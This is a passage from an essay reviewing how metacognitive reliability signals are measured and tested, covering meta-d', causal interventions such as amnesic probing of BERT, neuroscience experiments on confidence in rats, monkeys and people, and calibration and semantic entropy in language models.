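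For example, someone with a *d*′ of 2 and no preference for either answer is right 84% of the time. If she is an ideal observer who feels confident about 59% of her correct answers, she will feel confident about 14% of her errors. If she instead feels confident about 36% of her errors, and still about 59% of her correct answers, her ratings match those of an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1. Her meta-*d*′ is therefore 1, and the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.5.

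The ratio measures how informative the ratings are but does not identify what produced them. Rahnev notes in *Measuring metacognition* that it does not come from a model of how confidence judgments go wrong. A ratio of 0.5 might mean that noise enters between the signal and the rating, or that the person is relying on a poorer cue, such as how long she took to answer. Ratios above 1 also occur. Rahnev's earlier review describes models that attribute these ratios to evidence arriving after the decision, though he thinks the ratios may be partly an artefact of method.

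A high meta-*d*′ shows that something informative reaches the person's ratings, but not that the same signal affects anything else the person does, such as how long they look. Like the AUROC, meta-*d*′ can also be high for a signal that only the researcher reads, if the researcher computes it from a decoder's output instead of the person's ratings.

The measure also has statistical problems. Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognitive ability on seven large datasets. All were valid in the sense that they responded to changes in metacognition, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task. A person's scores on different days often agreed poorly, which makes it hard to tell who has better metacognition.

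### Removing or changing the signal

An experimenter who changes the signal directly can rule out a faint line or a lapse of attention as the common cause of the signal and the opt-out. Suppose inactivating the neurons that supply the signal makes the agent's opt-outs random. The agent will then be right on only 75% of the trials it answers, instead of 90%. If it is still right on 75% of trials when it has to answer all of them, its perception is intact and only its use of the signal is impaired.

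Baker and colleagues describe evidence of this kind for a brain area that responds to faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see something like a face, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. But such interventions often affect a whole region rather than one signal. Inactivating a region might make an animal impulsive or less interested in the sure reward, and either would change how often it opts out. Trials with a plain choice between a small and a large reward can test for these effects. Both raising and lowering the signal also helps, because impulsiveness would not explain why the animal opts out less when the signal is raised and more when it is lowered.

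An experimenter can change every number inside an artificial network, but isolating one signal is still hard. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove chosen linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe to find the information, then deleted the directions of activity that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still identify words.

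A probe could tell from BERT's activity where phrases began with 85% accuracy. Deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting detailed parts of speech, which probes could decode about as well, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, how well a probe did was unrelated to how much BERT's accuracy fell after the deletion. The phrase result depended on the set-up. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, deleting the phrase information lowered its accuracy by about one point.

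Deleting anything may harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), and this comparison failed for two of the three properties they tested. For detailed parts of speech, BERT's accuracy was 14.6% after the original method but 4.9% after random deletion. The original method had needed 765 deletions, and BERT's activity has only 768 dimensions, so the same number of random deletions leaves almost nothing.

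Two newer methods delete only one direction per label, which makes 45 for detailed parts of speech. With the simpler method, accuracy fell to 65.4%, while random deletion left it at 93.9%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore confirm that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the first experiment suggested. They did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable.

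Deletion may be the wrong kind of intervention anyway. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They judged each intervention by its completeness, meaning how thoroughly it changed the information about "boy", and its selectivity, meaning how far it left the information about "keys" alone. (This differs from the selectivity of a probe.) Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

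score = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores only 0.45. Methods that improved one tended to worsen the other, and none did well at every layer. But methods that changed "singular" to "plural" scored far better than methods that tried to delete the information. An experimenter studying a reliability signal may therefore learn more by switching it from low to high than by deleting it.

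### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned these techniques into a test for representation. She proposes that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

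Her test for use is demanding because nobody knows how the later layers of a network use information from the earlier ones, and a probe is only a stand-in for those later layers. An intervention should therefore make every plausible probe for the property less certain without changing the outputs of probes for other properties. In practice, researchers would train several probes and control for the properties most likely to interfere.

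To show that a model uses some information, removing that information must make the model's output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If it changes to 99% "was", the output is also worse, but the intervention has disturbed something else. By the same reasoning, removing a reliability signal should make a system opt out at the wrong times, because worse answers alone would not show that it was using the signal to decide when to opt out.

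To test for misrepresentation, an experimenter corrects the pattern when the model fails and sees whether the output improves. This test is harder to apply to reliability, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the signal was mistaken. In the four agents, a high signal goes with a 90% chance of being right, so some errors are expected. The experimenter needs a class of trials on which the signal is systematically too high, such as trials with a visual illusion that makes neurons agree on the wrong length. If lowering the signal on those trials leads the system to opt out of them, its earlier errors were partly due to the signal.

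Philosophers disagree about whether this last criterion is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because misrepresentation alone does not explain a failure. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies it to a network that compares faces. If an internal state indicates that two different expressions are the same, this helps explain the network's wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a single task, which limits what representation can explain.

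### Changing the threshold and the task

Even a clean intervention leaves open whether a system treats the signal as a guide to reliability or has merely acquired a habit of opting out when it is low. Changing the reward for opting out can separate these. In the following table, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one nothing, and the low and high signals again go with a 60% and a 90% chance of being right:

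| Sure reward | Chance of being right that makes answering worthwhile | Opt-outs from habit | Opt-outs if the system compares the signal with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Over 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 7 points | Over 70% | 50 | 50 |
| 9.5 points | Over 95% | 50 | 100 |

The new reward should be unfamiliar, and the experimenter should look at the first trials, before the system can learn a separate habit for it. An agent that had learnt how often it is right about faint lines would pass this test without reading the signal, so the test alone is not stronger than an intervention. It is most informative when combined with one. If the experimenter switches the signal from low to high, a system that uses it as a guide should answer more often when the sure reward is 7 points, but not when it is 5 or 9.5. An intervention that only made an animal impulsive would be unlikely to produce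 this pattern.

Transfer to a new task is also more informative when the experimenter combines it with an intervention on the signal. For example, she could train an animal to opt out only when judging lines, then change the signal while the animal judges dots or tries to remember a picture. If its opting out changes at once, the signal has a role beyond the line task. This would partly answer the objection that use is relative to a single task.

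Successful transfer does not rule out the interpretation in terms of food, which the faulty dispenser would test. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the brain may use separate signals for the reliability of vision and of memory. If so, changing the signal for vision should have no effect when the animal is trying to remember a picture.

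## Which reliability signals in human and animal brains are used?

Researchers can predict from a monkey's brain activity whether it is about to make a mistake, but they have rarely shown that the monkey uses this activity. The best evidence of use comes from experiments that silence or change part of a brain. Even there, the signal may reflect the reward the animal expects rather than how well it perceives.

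### Signals that predict accuracy

*A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reanalysed recordings from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps control eye movements. Two rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported the direction of motion by looking at a target on the left or right as soon as they were ready. The share of dots moving together ranged from none on the hardest trials to about half on the easiest. The monkeys completed 17,826 trials in eight sessions, while probes recorded 54 to 203 neurons at a time.

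The main analysis used only the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans to look at the left target. Earlier work suggests that these neurons accumulate evidence for leftward motion. For every choice of the left target, Zylberberg and Shadlen counted each neuron's spikes between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved. They then fitted a decoder of this form:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + …

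Here p is the predicted probability that the choice is correct, s_1 is the first neuron's standardised spike count, and the b's are weights fitted to the data. On new trials, the decoder's AUROC was 0.72. A decoder given only the position of the monkey's gaze before and after the eye movement reached 0.57, so differences in the eye movements cannot explain most of the result.

The result was unexpected because the average firing rate of these neurons reaches about the same level just before every leftward choice, regardless of how strong the motion was or how long the monkey took. The average hides differences between neurons. Suppose one neuron fires at 50 spikes per second before an easy choice and 30 before a hard one, while another does the reverse. Their average is 40 both times, but subtracting the second neuron's rate from the first's gives +20 for the easy choice and −20 for the hard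 one. In the recordings, some neurons fired more when the motion was strong and the choice quick, and others fired more the longer the decision took. The average activity of each group, two numbers per trial, predicted accuracy as well as the activity of all the neurons did.

The monkeys could not bet, wait longer or opt out, so they had no way to express confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen therefore compared the decoder's output with the confidence ratings of four people on a similar task. Both were higher for correct choices than for errors, rose with motion strength even among errors, and fell as decisions took longer. I think this resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Fast choices about strong motion are usually correct, so any decoder that predicts accuracy well will tend to give them high values, whether or not the monkey computes its own confidence.

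Zylberberg and Shadlen warn that the presence of this information does not imply that the monkey uses it. They suggest that it might, because later areas could easily compute a weighted sum of spikes and these neurons already send other areas information about where to look. But they have shown only that the signal can be decoded. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate confidence from the expectation of a reward, because the monkeys received a reward for being correct. The activity therefore carries metacognitive information, but whether it is a metacognitive representation remains open.

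Holding the stimulus constant provides a somewhat stronger test. Heereman, Walter and Heekeren (2015), in *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception*, scanned 20 people who judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, with the strength of the colour and motion fixed for each person. Before answering, people rated their certainty from 1 to 4. In both tasks, the more certain they were, the less active the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

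Neither differences in stimulus strength nor a signal specific to colour or motion can explain this result. The result therefore counts against the simplest object-level reading, on which the activity represents some feature of the dots. But people also took longer over judgments they were unsure of, so the activity may reflect the extra time or effort. Heereman and colleagues did not change the activity, so they could not tell whether it affected the ratings.

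### When confidence and accuracy come apart

People and animals are usually more confident when they are more accurate, so a signal that tracks accuracy will normally track confidence too. In *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018) separated accuracy from confidence in monkeys. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from LIP and helps direct the eyes.

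In Odegaard and colleagues' first task, two monkeys saw moving dots for a fifth of a second and reported their direction by looking at a target. On some trials they could instead opt out by choosing a target that gave a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when the motion was weak. At intermediate motion strengths, they were more accurate when they had declined to opt out than when they had no option to. The researchers trained a decoder to tell from activity in the colliculus which target the monkey had chosen. The decoder did better on trials where the monkey had declined to opt out, so the signal for the choice seemed to be stronger when the monkey was confident. But the monkeys were also more accurate on those trials.

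The second task kept accuracy the same while changing confidence. Some dots moved in the correct direction and others in the opposite direction. For example, 20% might move right and 10% left in one condition, and 40% right and 20% left in the other. Earlier experiments had suggested that accuracy depends on the ratio of correct to opposite motion, while confidence depends more on how much motion supports the answer. Over 23 sessions, the monkeys' *d*′ was statistically indistinguishable between the conditions, but they opted out less often when more motion supported the correct answer.

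Activity in the colliculus did not change in the same way. The decoder distinguished the monkeys' choices about equally well in both conditions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Odegaard and colleagues found no significant difference at any time after the motion began. A decoder trained on one condition also worked about as well on the other.

The colliculus therefore carries metacognitive information that did not account for the change in opting out. Its activity probably does affect the monkey's behavior, since it helps move the eyes to the chosen target. But using a signal to choose between left and right is different from using it to decide whether to answer at all. The evidence from this task better supports the object-level reading of the colliculus, although Odegaard and colleagues did find a weak correlation between the strength of the signal and the rate of opting out in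 the first task.

A decoder that distinguishes left from right may be poor at detecting confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen found that the weighted sum of LIP activity that best predicted the choice had an AUROC of only 0.57 for predicting its accuracy, although a different combination of the same neurons' activity carried much more information about accuracy. Odegaard and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by training another decoder to tell the two conditions apart directly, which had little success. Some other feature of the activity, such as its timing, could still differ between the conditions.

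### Evidence against the chosen answer

One explanation for the monkeys' behaviour is that evidence against the chosen answer has little influence on confidence. *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain* (Peters, Thesen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the human brain contains such evidence but makes little use of it when forming confidence.

Six people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, judged whether degraded pictures showed faces or houses. With a single button press, they gave both their answer and their confidence, high or low. They were correct on 81% of trials and responded faster with high confidence (1.06 seconds on average) than with low confidence (1.44 seconds).

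Peters and colleagues trained a decoder to recognise the type of picture and used its weights to estimate how much evidence for "face" and for "house" the brain contained on each trial. They then compared a balance rule, which subtracts the evidence against the answer from the evidence for it, with a rule that ignores the evidence against it. Suppose someone answers "face" once with 8 units of evidence for a face and 2 for a house, and again with 8 and 7. The balance rule gives 6 the first time and 1 the second, but the other rule gives 8 both times.

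The balance rule predicted people's answers much better than the other rule did, but it was no better at predicting their confidence. This could have happened because confidence is harder to predict from noisy recordings, so the researchers estimated how well they could have predicted it if people had used all the evidence optimally. Predictions of accuracy reached the corresponding limit, but predictions of confidence fell short of theirs. Peters and colleagues conclude that the evidence against the answer was available in the brain but people underused it when judging their confidence.

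If this is right, the brain can use a signal for one purpose and neglect it for another, even within a second or two. But the evidence is modest. A direct comparison of the two rules gave a 72.8% probability that the one-sided rule predicted confidence better, where 50% would favour neither. The interaction between the type of judgment and the rule was only just significant (P = 0.046), with six participants. No one altered the evidence in the brain, so the only support for a claim about use is which quantity best predicts behaviour. Both quantities also concern the picture, so both can be read as object-level.

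Several of the same researchers later argued that a sensible mechanism could produce this apparent mistake. Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021), in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, start from the fact that some sensory neurons receive strong inhibition from neurons that prefer a different stimulus, while others receive little. Their model has two kinds of unit. Accumulators add up the evidence for each answer separately:

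x_i(t) = max(x_i(t − 1) + S_i + noise, 0)

In this equation, x_i is the evidence accumulated so far for answer i, and S_i is the evidence that arrives at each step. Differencing units subtract the evidence for the other answer, j:

δ_i(t) = max(x_i(t) − x_j(t) + noise, 0)

The model gives an answer when one of the differences exceeds a threshold. Evidence then accumulates for a little longer, and the model bases its confidence on the accumulator for the chosen answer, without subtracting the other. Suppose the threshold is 20. The model answers "face" when the face accumulator is just over 30 and the house accumulator is at 10, and also when they are just over 50 and at 30. The difference is the same, but the accumulator that determines confidence is 20 higher in the second case.

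The accumulators are also useful for detecting that something is there at all. Subtraction would hinder detection, because weak evidence of any kind might matter. On this account, overconfidence about strong but conflicting evidence is a side effect of using a circuit that also serves detection. Maniscalco and colleagues report that the model reproduces accuracy, response times, average confidence and meta-*d*′ across earlier experiments better than a version that bases confidence on the differencing units. This makes the mechanism plausible, although a good fit to behaviour does not establish that the brain works this way.

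The model also shows that the brain can use a signal as a guide to reliability even if the signal is not an ideal one. A high accumulator value usually accompanies a correct answer. If learning or evolution connected the accumulator to opting out for that reason, it would meet the earlier conditions for a metacognitive representation. In Odegaard and colleagues' second task, it would then indicate more reliability than there was, so the monkeys would opt out too rarely.

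### What causes the dissociations?

Psychologists have since become more doubtful that people ignore evidence against their answers. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), Rahnev reviews well over 50 perceptual studies from the past 15 years. He finds strong support for the behavioural effect that stronger evidence for every answer raises confidence even when accuracy stays the same. But most of the evidence goes against the explanation that confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer. In a comparison of 13 models, this explanation ranked 12th and 11th in two experiments, but 2nd in a third.

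Rahnev illustrates the difficulty with a task in which people decide which of two circles contains more dots. In his simulation, accuracy falls from 83% when the circles contain 100 and 80 dots to 52% when they contain 100 and 99. A rule that bases confidence only on the evidence for the chosen circle gives high confidence on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, because the larger of two noisy values tends to be higher when the underlying numbers are nearly equal. People, however, are less confident on the hard trials.

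Rahnev considers variance neglect the most promising explanation for most of the dissociations. Some conditions make the evidence inside the brain stronger on average and also more variable, and people do not fully adjust for the additional variability. In the following example, positive evidence favours the correct answer, and the person feels confident whenever the evidence for either answer exceeds 2:

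| Condition | Average evidence | Standard deviation | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stimulus | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Strong stimulus | 2 | 2 | 84% | 52% |

To be equally confident in both conditions, the person would have to raise her cutoff from 2 to 4 when the stimulus was strong. She could do that only if some process in her brain responded to how noisy the evidence was. Experiments suggest that people adjust for large differences in variability, but not enough.

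Medha Shekhar and Rahnev looked for the cause in artificial neural networks, whose internal evidence they could inspect. They tested three network designs with three ways of increasing overall stimulus strength. Every network showed the same dissociation as people, and stronger stimuli always produced more variable internal evidence. This supports variance neglect as an explanation for people too, though only by analogy.

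Variance neglect resembles the example of the hand that follows the mean of the five neurons and ignores their variance. If the brain has a state that correlates with how noisy its evidence currently is, people's confidence depends on that state less than it should. Rahnev's conclusion does not undermine Odegaard and colleagues' main result, because their monkeys opted out at different rates with the same accuracy, whatever caused the difference. It does weaken Peters and colleagues' interpretation of their recordings, because they compared only two rules, neither of which involved variance neglect.

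### Silencing parts of the brain

Much of the work on confidence in animals goes back to two recording experiments. In one, Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to classify mixtures of smells. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes, whose firing varied with how likely the rat's choice was to be correct. When rats could abandon a trial instead of waiting for a reward, they did so more often if their choice was likely to be wrong.

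Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen (2009) recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could opt out and take a smaller, certain reward. According to Odegaard and colleagues, the neurons fired most when the monkey correctly chose the target that the neurons responded to, least when it correctly chose the opposite target, and at an intermediate rate when it opted out. The monkeys did not learn that they could opt out until after the motion had appeared, and presumably after they had made up their minds.

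In both experiments, a signal correlated with a choice that confidence should influence, which Zylberberg and Shadlen could not show. Both signals also have a simple object-level interpretation. Intermediate activity in LIP may indicate only that the evidence for left and right was nearly equal, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex may indicate that a reward was unlikely.

Other researchers then silenced brain regions. Yutaka Komura and colleagues (2013) inactivated the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, in monkeys. The monkeys opted out more often but judged the stimuli as well as before. Armin Lak and colleagues (2014) inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. This disrupted the relation between the rats' confidence and how long they would wait for a reward, but their choices remained as accurate as before.

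Both results provide evidence that recordings cannot, because the interventions changed behaviour without changing perceptual accuracy. Lak and colleagues' result is more informative about whether the signal is used. A monkey might opt out more often because it has come to prefer a guaranteed reward, but a general change of this kind would not stop a rat from waiting longer after its better choices.

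Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, found both kinds of effect in one experiment. Their rats saw a striped patch covered in visual noise and touched one side of a screen for horizontal stripes and the other for vertical. The researchers rewarded 70% of correct answers after a varying delay. After answering, a rat could wait or give up and start a new trial. In the control sessions, rats waited 4.7 seconds longer after correct answers than after errors, and longer when the stripes stood out more clearly.

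The researchers had given neurons in one of two regions an artificial receptor, so that a drug could temporarily inhibit them. One region was the anterior cingulate cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the other was the basolateral amygdala, which lies deeper in the brain. The clarity of the stripes had three levels:

| | Control | Cingulate inhibited | Amygdala inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
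| Change in average waiting time | – | 3.5 seconds longer | 4.6 seconds shorter |
| Extra waiting for each step in clarity | 1.9 seconds | No significant effect | 1.6 seconds |
| Change in accuracy | – | None detected | None detected |
| Change in meta-*d*′ ÷ *d*′ | – | −0.24 | None detected |

Inhibiting the amygdala made the rats less patient, but they still adjusted their waiting to the clarity of the stripes. This shows what a general change in patience looks like. By comparison, inhibiting the cingulate cortex largely removed the adjustment, though the rats still waited longer for clearer stripes when they had answered correctly. Few waits came near the 40-second maximum, so the rats had not reached the limit of how long they could wait.

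This is good evidence that rats use some reliability signal to decide how long to wait, and that the cingulate cortex contributes to the process. It does not identify the signal, because the researchers inhibited the cingulate cortex but did not record from it during the task. The cingulate cortex might carry the signal, or it might connect a signal from elsewhere to the process that controls waiting.

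The object-level reading also remains possible, because a rat that represents only that food is likely to arrive should wait longer. Zylberberg and Shadlen suggest testing this reading by varying the size of the reward independently of the chance of being correct. They cite a study by Fan and colleagues that found information about both accuracy and expected reward in two regions of the monkey brain, the caudate nucleus and the frontal eye fields.

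### Effects on learning

An object-level explanation is harder to defend if the same signal affects several kinds of behaviour. Stolyarova and colleagues looked for an effect on learning. For each rat, they found two versions of the stimulus that it judged equally well, although it waited longer after one than the other. They then reversed the rule, so that the rat had to touch the opposite side of the screen, and trained it with only one version.

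The control rats that trained with their high-confidence version learnt the new rule faster. Their accuracy over the whole training period was about 11 percentage points higher, though both groups eventually reached a similar level. Inhibiting either region removed the advantage.

Expected food is a less natural explanation here, because the rats had earned about the same amount from both versions before the rule changed. But another object-level explanation is that a rat that is more certain it saw horizontal stripes has more reason to apply what it learns to horizontal stripes. Its degree of belief about the stripes could control both learning and waiting, as Carruthers would expect, even if the rat represents nothing about its own perception. The more vivid version may also have been easier to learn from.

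The amygdala result casts some doubt on the idea that a single process uses the reliability signal. Rats with an inhibited amygdala still waited longer when the stripes were clearer, so a reliability signal was apparently still reaching the process that controls waiting. Yet their confidence no longer helped them to learn. The simplest interpretation is that waiting and learning depend on partly different processes, and that Stolyarova and colleagues disrupted only the one used for learning.

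### Raising and lowering confidence

Stimulating the brain can change confidence in either direction. Rahnev describes two experiments in which researchers applied brief magnetic pulses through the skull to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobes. Trains of three pulses, which inhibit the region, lowered people's confidence, while single pulses, which probably excite it, raised confidence. Neither changed people's accuracy. This pattern would be expected if the region carried a signal that people use to judge their confidence, but the pulses affect many neurons with different roles and might also have changed how people used the rating scale.

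Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. Christopher Fetsch and colleagues (2014) found the same combination when they electrically stimulated motion-sensitive areas in monkeys. Both research groups argue that stimulation added noise to the brain's representation of the stimulus. Confidence should have fallen if the process that sets it fully allowed for this noise, but it rose, as variance neglect predicts. These interventions show that activity in sensory areas influences confidence, but they count against the idea that the brain accurately monitors how noisy those areas are.

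In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) tried to change a more specific pattern of activity. They first scanned 17 people who judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. A decoder could distinguish correct answers from errors in every region they examined, including visual cortex, but it could distinguish high confidence from low mainly in frontal and parietal regions.

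They also measured how strongly activity in each region favoured left or right. This strength predicted whether people were correct but did not reliably predict their confidence. As in the monkeys' colliculus, the brain contained information about accuracy that did not appear to determine confidence.

Ten people then did four days of neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. In the scanner, they tried to make a disc on a screen as large as possible, and earned more money for a larger disc. For two days, the disc grew when activity in their frontal and parietal regions resembled the pattern for high confidence, and for another two days it grew when the activity resembled the pattern for low confidence. Half started with high confidence and half with low. Afterwards, they could not guess which order they had followed.

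Confidence ratings rose in nine of ten cases after training for high confidence and fell in seven of ten after training for low confidence. If the 20 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 16 would go in the intended direction about 0.6% of the time. In the first week, training for high confidence raised ratings by about 0.4 points on the four-point scale. The downward effect was weaker and barely significant (P = 0.047 on a one-sided test). Cortese and colleagues report no change in how accurately people judged the motion.

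Of the human experiments, this one comes closest to setting a signal while holding the evidence fixed. People's confidence moved in opposite directions for the two patterns, which is hard to explain by practice or fatigue. An object-level explanation based on reward is also weak, because people earned money for both patterns. Another object-level explanation remains possible, because the training might have made the motion look stronger or weaker without making it easier to judge.

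People used the signal to give a confidence rating. Cortese and colleagues argue that the training did more than change people's willingness to give high ratings, but they did not test whether the training also changed how people check, wait or opt out. The experiment therefore provides evidence that some process uses this pattern when people judge their confidence, but it does not show whether the pattern guides anything else they do.

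### Deciding when to stop looking

A person who is unsure what she is seeing can keep looking. *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation* (Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian, 2020) studied this kind of control in 20 people. Each person saw a sequence of striped patches, four per second, and judged which of two overlapping sets of orientations, labelled blue and orange, the patches came from. Each patch provided only partial evidence.

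In one session, Balsdon and colleagues asked people to answer as soon as they thought they had reached a certain chance of being correct:

| Target | Accuracy achieved | Typical number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 6.5 |
| 85% | 80% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 15.0 |

People looked for longer when they needed to be surer, though not for long enough to reach the two higher targets. A fixed habit of stopping would not produce this adjustment, so changing the target serves the same purpose as changing the sure reward in an opt-out task. But a person could have adjusted just by waiting for more patches, without assessing her evidence.

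In another session, the same people rated their confidence after each answer. Those who had adjusted their stopping point more appropriately also gave ratings that better distinguished their correct answers from their errors. Their ability at the task did not explain this relation. The relation remained after excluding two unusual participants, though the evidence was weaker (P = 0.026 instead of 0.004). The relation suggests that stopping and rating draw on a shared ability, but it is a correlation across 20 people. Balsdon and colleagues did not manipulate confidence, so they did not directly test the causal claim in their title.

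The task can also easily be interpreted at the object level, much like the one in which the monkey chooses the longest line. To stop at 85%, a person needs to represent only that there is an 85% chance that the patches come from the orange set.

Balsdon and colleagues also found that people stopped using evidence even when they did not have to stop. The researchers replayed sequences that people had already judged, but this time the researchers chose how many patches to show. When people saw at least four more patches than they had chosen to see the first time, their answers were not significantly more accurate. A model in which people silently made up their minds before the sequence ended fitted their answers better than one in which they kept accumulating evidence. Their confidence, however, still depended on the later patches.

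The confidence that people report at the end reflects evidence that arrived after they stopped, so it can't be exactly the signal that made them stop. An earlier estimate of confidence could still have made them stop. A researcher could test this by shifting confidence up or down with neurofeedback and then letting people choose when to answer. If the same signal controls stopping, people should look at fewer patches after training for high confidence and more after training for low confidence.

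## Do language models carry information about their own reliability?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Researchers have found several reliability signals in language models, so these models carry metacognitive information. But a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others, so a signal that tracks this general difficulty will also predict a model's errors.

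### Token probabilities and temperature

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z_1 ÷ T) + exp(z_2 ÷ T) + …]

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The system usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

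Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives these letters scores of 3, 1 and 0. Ignoring all other tokens, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 57% | 26% | 17% |

The model favours A at both temperatures. If its favoured answer to questions like this one is correct only 57% of the time, the model is overconfident at a temperature of 1 and well calibrated at 2.5. Adjusting the temperature to make a model's confidence match its accuracy is called temperature scaling.

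In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of models from the AI company Anthropic. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made it less accurate and worse calibrated. Further training on human feedback also seemed to ruin the models' calibration, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it on three tests.

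### Why three measures of reliability can disagree

Researchers can look for a reliability signal in a model's token probabilities, for example by taking the probability of the least likely token in a longer answer. They can also fit a probe to the model's internal activity, or ask the model to state how confident it is (its verbal confidence). Companies often do not give outsiders access to the internals of their commercial models, so much of the evidence about the most capable models concerns verbal confidence.

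These measures can disagree because they capture different things. A token probability is the probability that a particular token comes next, which depends on phrasing as well as fact. A probe can combine information that has no effect on the output. Verbal confidence is text, so it depends on how people in the training data express confidence and on how the researcher words the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use only one wording.

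Verbal and token-based confidence may also draw on activity at different moments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes could explain about 75% of the variation in verbal confidence from activity just after the answer, but only about 20% from activity just before it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in another model, probes could predict verbal and token-based confidence from the same activity, largely independently of each other.

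Studies disagree about which measure is best. Some find verbal confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while others find the reverse for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

### Uncertainty over words and over facts

A model can split its probability between different phrasings of the same answer, so uncertainty about the wording doesn't imply uncertainty about the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of a correct answer that could be phrased as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

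*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) deals with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Researchers draw several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same. They then compute the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

In this formula, p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. It gives "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. The entropy over exact wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0 because every answer has the same meaning. If the model had named Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne three times, both entropies would be 1.57 bits.

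*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only their initial training on text are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. If 70% of such a model's answers to a question agree in meaning, that answer tends to be correct about 70% of the time. This is surprising because the training rewards the model for predicting tokens, not for assigning the right probabilities to facts.

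Uncertainty over meanings still differs from the chance of being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that an open-ended question can have many acceptable answers. A model asked to suggest a date might name ten different days, all suitable. Conversely, a model that repeats the same mistake shows little uncertainty over meanings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, drawing five answers to each. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, whereas probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. The models had learned the misconceptions and usually stated them consistently.

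### Early work on self-evaluation and probes

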